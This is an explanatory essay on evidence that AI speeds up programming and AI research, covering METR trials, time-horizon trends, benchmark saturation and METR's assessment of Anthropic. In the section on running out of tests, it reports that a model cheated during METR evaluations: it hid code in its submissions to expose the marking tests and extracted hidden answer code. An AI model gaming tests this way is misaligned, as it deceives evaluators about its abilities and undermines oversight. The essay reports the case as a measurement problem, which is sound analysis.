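Early trials found that AI made programmers much faster. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21 per cent, with a wide margin of error. An earlier trial found a 56 per cent gain on writing a very basic web server. That task was unlike most programming work and probably resembled much of what the AI had seen in training.

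Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) used real work instead in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR trial with 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, averaging two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take before a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for it. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

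| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that took an hour without AI thus took about 71 minutes with it, while the developers believed it had taken about 48. They were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longer than others, so their mistake was specifically about AI's effect. This is a good reason to discount what AI companies' staff report about how much AI helps them, at least until someone checks those reports against a control.

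Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it did not help. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code, and much of the knowledge needed to work on them was not written down. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. Several of these conditions do not hold for new or unfamiliar projects, where AI might have saved time even in early 2025. The size of the slowdown was also uncertain, with a range of 2 to 39 per cent.

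### Why METR had to change its trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, with a range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate is 4 per cent less, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more, so both ranges include the possibility that AI had no effect.

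METR believes that the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

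Withholding tasks from a trial can hide a large saving from AI. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47 per cent. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial will show no saving.

Time had also become harder to measure, because developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did unrelated work while waiting for one, could not easily say how long a task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the new data suggest "material acceleration". That is reasonable given what was missing from the trial, but the measured results alone could not establish it, and METR calls them very weak evidence for the size of the change.

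METR is considering several replacements, each with a drawback. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the rules, but would cover less work. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks, but would bring back the artificial conditions of the early trials. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also prevent withholding, but would make it even harder to recruit people who rely on AI.

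### Anthropic's training-code task

A different kind of experiment gives the whole job to the AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test the company runs on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

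Anthropic made this measurement itself, on its own products. It warns that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that the gain should not be read as a speed-up of real training. The speed-up rose 17-fold in eleven months, from 3 times to 52 times, but the same change measured as running time saved is a rise from 67 to 98 per cent. The human comparison stops at eight hours, so it does not show how far a person could get in a month.

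The comparison between models is more informative because the task stayed the same. It is strong evidence that Claude became much better at improving code towards a fixed goal, in a period when METR's trials could barely detect any effect on developers' working time. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic's task has an exact goal and an automatic score, while METR's developers had to satisfy human reviewers and unwritten standards in projects they already knew well.

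### From single tasks to research programmes

The work that AI does not speed up limits how much faster the whole project gets, as in Tadepalli's model. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If programming takes 40 days of a 100-day project, making it 52 times as fast makes the project only about 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic has run into this limit because people there cannot review code as quickly as Claude now produces it.

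Results from small experiments may also fail to carry over to large systems. In a second test, Anthropic gave teams of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They devised all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

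Trials of single tasks can also underestimate the effect of AI. They start from work that people had already planned to do, whereas some of METR's developers said they chose different tasks when they had agents. Such trials miss low-effort attempts at ideas that nobody would otherwise have tried, even if those attempts prove very valuable. Trials of two-hour tasks also miss what happens over months, when a poor choice of direction can waste all the time saved by faster programming.

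To measure the effect on a whole research programme, a company would have to make some teams work without AI for months, on problems comparable to the other teams' problems. There are few such companies, and each has only a few large projects at a time, so chance differences between teams could easily hide the effect. METR struggled to find individual developers who would give up AI for half their tasks, and a company would have to give it up on some teams while its competitors kept using it.

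## Measured trends in what AI systems can do

The best-known measure of how much work AI systems can do is METR's time horizon, which Tadepalli used as his index of capability. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures come from The Information's account of the update, as Faisal (2026) relays it in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

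The results were much weaker on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, which is some improvement on the models of a year earlier, which were "clearly below the bar".

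Training methods explain part of this gap. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, because the results may take years to become clear. AI systems that improve AI need to do both kinds of work, but the 3.6-month figure mainly describes work that a computer can check. METR has too few judgement tasks to tell how fast models are improving at them.

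### How METR builds a time horizon

Most of METR's tasks come from software work. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), used 170 tasks, from small everyday programming steps to machine-learning research problems meant to take an expert about eight hours. People who know the field but are new to the task attempt each one, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. If nobody succeeds, METR estimates the time.

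An AI system then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) set out the formula in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, and it is equivalent to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the system's 50 per cent horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The table shows the result for a horizon of one hour and a β of 1.

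| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the system succeeds |
|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |

In this example the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's paper, found a ratio of about a fifth for real systems. The gap can be much wider, as with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR first estimated its horizons at about 14 hours for 50 per cent success and about one hour for 80 per cent.

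The more useful figure depends on who checks the work. An argument on Gary Marcus's page *Misplaced panic over AI progress* is that a 50 per cent success rate can transform research, where a person reviews each result and discards the failures. A company that sends the output straight to customers needs between 95 and 99.9 per cent. With a β of 1, the 99 per cent horizon is about a hundredth of the 50 per cent one.

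A 16-hour horizon refers to a person's working time, and the system itself usually finishes much faster. METR (2026) warns against the common misreading that the system can work alone for 16 hours.

### The series since GPT-4

The table shows METR's 50 per cent horizons for some leading models. The first four values come from the larger task set that METR (2026) introduced in January. They predate a March correction that lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent.

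| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

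The doubling time depends on the period and on the set of tasks.

| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Whole series since 2019 | 196 days |
| Since 2023, January 2026 tasks | 131 days |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days |
| Since 2024, January 2026 tasks | 89 days |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days (3.6 months) |

Growth therefore became faster around 2024, which is acceleration in the strict sense. There is no clear sign that it has accelerated again since. The rise from 89 to 110 days doesn't show a slowdown either, because changing the tasks alone moved the estimate for the same period by 20 days.

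Part of the speed-up in 2024 may come from the scale used to measure it. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

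The best models crossed this easy stretch in 2024, which probably made their progress look faster than it was. The easy stretch cannot explain the later growth, which all happened above it. The horizon rose from 1 hour in February 2025 to at least 16 hours in March 2026, which is at least four doublings in 13 months.

The estimated horizon of any single model is very uncertain. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper bound is about three and a half doublings above the lower bound, or about a year of progress at the latest rate.

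The doubling time is better established than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. An error that affects all the tasks equally raises or lowers every horizon by the same factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged.

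ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and the true growth is faster than METR's figures show.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of abilities. It combines 37 benchmarks, according to Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Few models have been tested on all of them, and the benchmarks differ in difficulty, so Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. Models tested on several benchmarks link the easy ones to the hard ones. This puts old and new models on one scale even when no single benchmark could measure both. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 points.

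In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score on its index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, compared with roughly 8 before. Growth has been steady since then, and Epoch's later estimate, using data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

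As Chalmers warned, the shape of growth depends on the scale, so a steady gain in points does not mean that ability grows in a straight line. The writer and investor Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. The two measures thus roughly agree on the pace and shape of growth, with one increase in the growth rate around 2024 and nearly steady exponential growth in task length since.

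### From 16 hours to a working year

A person works about 2,000 hours a year. Increasing the horizon from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. The table's starting point is March 2026, when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview.

| Doubling time | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months | late 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 25 months | spring 2028 |
| 7 months | 49 months | spring 2030 |

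GPT-6 Astra's result barely changes the estimate. If its working week means a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 2,000 hours in May 2028. Requiring 80 per cent success delays the date by about seven months. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon at about 4 hours, which is nine doublings short of 2,000 hours, or 32 months at the same pace.

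A system with a one-year horizon might still fall short of human level. It would fail half of year-long tasks, and METR's tasks are more self-contained than most year-long projects, in which people have to work with others and decide what to do next. Performance on real work is also much weaker. Using the companies' internal data, Naam calculates 80 per cent horizons of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

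Some forecasters expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially because, in Todd's account, a system that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A commenter on his essay objects that people do not work this way, since a junior programmer who can complete a large feature in a few weeks cannot necessarily plan a million-line project.

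*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, used a faster-than-exponential curve. When GPT-5 came out with an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called this strong evidence against the curve, which reached 4 hours by the end of 2025. He could not see how any model would improve eightfold by then. By Naam's figure, Mythos Preview reached 4 hours only a few months late. But according to Naam, the curve implied tasks of several months by November 2026, while METR's update found about a week.

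### Stacked S-curves

Ge and colleagues argue that METR's data fit a very different future about equally well. They fitted a single S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in hours per year begins to slow, falls on 6 June 2025. METR had placed the inflection point of such a curve far in the future.

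They also propose a reason for progress to level off. In their model, a system's horizon depends on two technologies that multiply each other:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base is what a language model can do without special training in reasoning. The reasoning term applies only to models trained to work through problems step by step, a method OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. If base and reasoning each follow an S-curve, reasoning can keep overall growth high after the base has levelled off. Ge and colleagues place the inflection point of the base in November 2024 and that of reasoning in June 2026. Without another breakthrough, progress would then level off.

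Their theorem covers a simpler case, the product of any number of equally steep S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced in time. The product's growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of curves that have not yet levelled off. With three curves, the product at first grows three times as fast as a single curve does early on, then about twice as fast, then about as fast, and finally stops growing. After the last inflection point, the product is at least a quarter of its maximum.

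In this simple case, growth can only slow down, but measured growth sped up around 2024. The fitted model allows for the speed-up because its reasoning term contributes nothing until the technology arrives, so a breakthrough can raise the growth rate. The disagreement is therefore about how often to expect breakthroughs, a question Ge and colleagues leave open.

The fit is weak evidence of a plateau. The single S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. But this measure counts a ten-minute error equally whether a model's horizon is seconds or hours, so the newest few models dominate the result. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which gives every model similar weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them. They present plateauing as a plausible alternative,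 not a firm forecast.

Later models provide a better test. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point. In June 2025 the leading model was OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and Grok 4 reached 1 hour 50 minutes the following month. The single S-curve therefore implies a ceiling of three or four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had probably passed that ceiling by the end of November 2025, and Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra have far exceeded it.

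The two-part model allows more growth, but apparently not enough. Its forecast stays close to METR's old exponential curve until July 2026. A horizon that doubled every seven months from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks would have reached about seven hours by then. The reasoning term is then just past half its maximum, so it can add at most about one more doubling, and the base has almost stopped growing. This suggests a ceiling of roughly 14 hours. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in March, and GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 in September. METR used different tasks for these models, but its first change of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by only about half, too little to explain the difference.

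The prediction of a plateau by a specific date has therefore failed for software tasks, but a later plateau is still possible. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 because companies could not keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning so rapidly. Spending on one training method can grow much faster than total spending only while it is a small share of the total. The latest doubling time is much shorter than the earlier seven months, so the predicted slowdown has not clearly begun.

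### Was Claude Mythos Preview a sharp turn?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Todd interpreted the gain on Anthropic's own capability index as about six months of progress in two. METR's 80 per cent time horizon rose from about one hour to about four. At the latest rate, those two doublings would take a little over seven months.

One of several possible explanations is that Anthropic had been behind on the field-wide index and was catching up. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview at about 161 on Epoch's scale. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and eight months of growth at 14 to 16 points a year would bring that to between 159 and 161, so Mythos Preview was on trend for the field as a whole. These estimates are not independent evidence, however, because they convert Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale.

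A larger training run could also have produced a real but temporary jump. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, and Todd takes this as a sign that it is about five times as large. Spending more on one model brings abilities forward, but a company cannot multiply its spending by five every two months. In Anthropic's own data, the next model in its usual Opus line, announced nine days later, was back on the earlier trend, which fits the idea that size caused the jump.

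Todd thinks catching up, chance and a larger training run are more likely explanations for the jump than models having learned general skills for long tasks or AI having made Anthropic's researchers much faster. He thinks AI was still helping the researchers too little to explain it.

GPT-6 Astra's 167 points in September 2026 are also consistent with a return to trend, since they imply growth of about 14 points a year from the estimated 161 in April. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models could show a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate. He argues that this reading fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, because they continue the faster growth. Mythos Preview's result alone cannot show which reading is right, because the uncertainty in a single METR measurement is as large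 as the jump.

By the measure that AI Impacts used for other technologies, the jump equaled about five months of progress, far less than the ten years required to be counted. But a ten-year jump is almost impossible when the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, because the horizon would have to become ten billion times as long.

### Running out of tests

METR now has too few long tasks to measure the best systems precisely. In February 2026 it already described its enlarged task set as "nearly saturated", and Todd says its longest task takes 30 hours. When a system succeeds at most of the tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore treats time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable. The November update extends the range, but for most of the new tasks, METR estimated how long people would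 take. If these estimates are wrong by a larger factor for long tasks than for short ones, the doubling time will be wrong too.

Cheating also makes these measurements more uncertain. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested under the same conditions. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

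Suppose a system passes six out of ten tasks of a certain length, three of them by cheating. Its success rate is 60 per cent if the cheating counts as success, 30 per cent if it counts as failure, and 43 per cent if METR discards those three tasks. This choice determines whether the horizon is longer or shorter than these tasks. Undetected cheating is counted as success, so ability could appear to grow when only the skill at exploiting faulty tests has grown.

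Other benchmarks have gone from almost unsolved to almost fully solved within months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems on which the best score in July 2025 was about 5 per cent. It also reports 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. The best score on that test in March 2026 was 0.5 per cent. But ARC Prize, which runs the test, obtained 99.9 per cent only with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's working memory. The same model scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software, so whether a benchmark is saturated can depend on the software around the model.

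Security tests show the same pattern. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, typically in about 15 hours and for $168. The underlying skill may have improved smoothly, since all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a jump. Even so, the institute did not predict the change, and a test that every recent model passes cannot measure how much further the skill has advanced.

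## Observations from inside the AI companies

The evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research is inside the companies, in the scores of unreleased models, the records of training runs and the experience of the staff. Benchmark scores of released models don't show it. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine a large part of this evidence, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because AI helps with the research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

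### What METR examined

METR's staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

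Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores for internal models, records of how efficient training methods had become, figures for computing power and headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

Much of the new information concerned models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR neither requested nor received access to these models, and worked from records and interviews. To place an unreleased model on the same timeline as the public ones, METR could use the date when most Anthropic employees got access to it. From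 that date, the model can help build its successor while the public still has the previous generation.

### How much faster

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anthropic also calculates for its unreleased models. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. If AECI scores track the time horizon as Epoch's have, then when a company's score rises twice as fast, its models' time horizon doubles in half the time, which is acceleration in the strict sense.

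| Basis of the estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The 95 per cent interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out choices METR had to make in its analysis. One of these is an assumption about how difficulty is spread across the tasks, which determines how many points a given improvement is worth. Different assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well. A result of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic made 13 months of progress at the earlier rate in one year, and 2.9 would mean almost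 three years' worth.

The overall judgement also rests on evidence that METR could not publish. The judgement compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and applies only to well-specified tasks. Most but not all of the METR staff on the project agreed with it.

Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case comparing Anthropic's models with theirs would understate Anthropic's progress. METR does not settle which explanation is right.

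Catching up could also account for part of the rise. A company that starts a year behind the leaders and draws level within a year makes two years of progress in one, even if the leaders advance at their old pace. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, thinks much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up. METR lists an unusually slow period before late 2025 as a reason its estimate may be too high. The newest internal models are harder to explain this way, because they are better than any model the public has seen. But other companies have unreleased models too, and nobody has measured them all on the same scale.

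### A bend in the curve

After the release of Claude Mythos Preview, it was unclear whether Anthropic had made a single jump or moved to a faster rate of progress. Each batch of newer models has strengthened the case for a faster rate. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's September 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and that the figure for Claude Haiku 5.5 was about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

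The result is a faster rate of progress, with no sudden leap in ability. The change dates from about October 2025, and a year later METR, with access to internal data, still thought the new rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A company could therefore progress much faster for most of a year before even well-informed observers agreed that it had sped up.

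### Why METR credits AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic used more computing power every year, but it had also done so before the acceleration. Steady growth in computing power can explain why the scores continue to rise, but not why they began to rise faster.

Something else must therefore have grown, and METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI. If the growth rate has doubled and the contributions simply add up, AI would have added 0.8 times the old rate and everything else 0.2 times. If growth is only 1.3 times the old rate, AI would have added 0.24 times the old rate.

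METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration when it began in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that the staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), a podcast script from 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez argues that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. The argument works well against a single breakthrough, which would produce one jump and then a return to the old rate. It is weaker against hiring, because in the growth equation used for AI research, a permanently larger staff raises the growth rate, and the effect fades only as ideas become harder to find. METR had Anthropic's headcount data and may have been able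 to rule out hiring as the explanation, but the public cannot repeat the calculation.

According to Naam's summary, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and that the share due to AI remains open. This conflicts with METR's analysis less than it seems to, because METR rules out only a change in the growth of *training* compute, and money also buys staff, data and computing power for experiments. If those inputs began to grow faster at the same time as Anthropic's staff adopted better AI tools, outsiders would find it very hard to separate the two effects. Some of the extra money may also come from selling better AI, in which case AI would be a cause of the acceleration by a slower route.

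The interviews give some idea of how AI helps. Brinsa relays one researcher's account that staff were once put off some experiments because coding up an idea could take two days, but that they now test many more with AI. This is a plausible way for AI to speed up research, but the account doesn't show how often the additional ideas succeed.

### Bottlenecks over the next year

METR considered the limits on new algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It therefore sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further.

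This is one of METR's most important conclusions for the dispute over sudden turns, but also one of its least certain. Models of AI research suggest that a shortage of computing power for experiments could stop the feedback, as Tadepalli warned. METR had internal data on the question, but says that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail and that it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic also removed the details of the analysis, so other economists can't test them against their own estimates.

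uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, contains METR's reasons for doubt in both directions. The acceleration could be greater than estimated if growth has risen again recently, or if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds progress further. AECI growth has also sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects. On the other side, the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, accepts these limits and still considers the central finding significant.

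### A twelvefold gain and a twofold speed-up

Anthropic's staff report a much larger effect than METR measured. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji reactions on how much the best internal model helped them. In October 2026, they said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, this was double the figure from a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

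By Amdahl's law, a gain of this size can speed up a whole project only twofold if part of the work does not get faster. Suppose a research project takes 110 days, of which people spend 60 writing code and analysing results and 50 waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding and analysis 12 times as fast, those 60 days shrink to 5 but the wait stays at 50, so the project takes 55 days, half as long as before.

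The table repeats this calculation for other reports from Anthropic's staff. The figure for Mythos 5 is half the October average.

| Gain in people's own work | When staff reported it | Days for the whole project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80 | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | Claude Mythos Preview | 65 | 1.7 times |
| 6 times | Claude Mythos 5 | 60 | 1.8 times |
| 12 times | October 2026 | 55 | 2.0 times |
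| Unlimited | – | 50 | 2.2 times |

In this example, doubling the gain from 6 to 12 speeds up the project by only about a tenth. Progress can therefore stay fairly steady even when reported gains are enormous. Even if people's own work became infinitely fast, the project would run only 2.2 times as fast. To go faster, the company would need more computing power for experiments or a way to learn as much from fewer of them. AI might help with the latter, for instance by finding mistakes before an experiment begins.

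The day counts are invented, and the reports come from polls with different questions and participants. The reported gains may also be much too high. METR calls the Slack polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort. In METR's first trial of experienced developers, AI slowed them down, though they believed it had made them faster. A few enthusiastic respondents can also greatly raise such an average.

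Earlier reports from Anthropic met similar doubts. According to a thread quoted by the LessWrong user wunan, heavy users of Opus 4.5 reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of more than 3. One reply called the numbers hard to believe given METR's trial. In May, METR (2026) criticised a different Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

"Productive" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a strict definition, under which a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if each technical employee could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. By that definition, a fourfold gain from the AI of the time was very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before the announcement of Mythos Preview, gave an estimate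 of about 1.6 times for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic.

METR (2026) asked people separately about the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People who save time on a task often spend some of it on less important tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times a year later. METR had reasons to suspect that even the value estimates were too high.

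### What Anthropic removed

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the report's conclusions depended on it, which they did. A table in the published version describes the gaps in general terms. Bot Mutiny lists some of them, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

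Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the gaps make its work harder to check. But he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing what drives the speed-up could give competitors a "roadmap" and so increase the risks that worry METR.

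The argument has some merit. If a particular method doubled the pace of research, describing it could spread the acceleration to companies with weaker safeguards. The argument applies less clearly to summary figures, such as how much of the acceleration came from each stage of training. Outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic removed more than it needed to.

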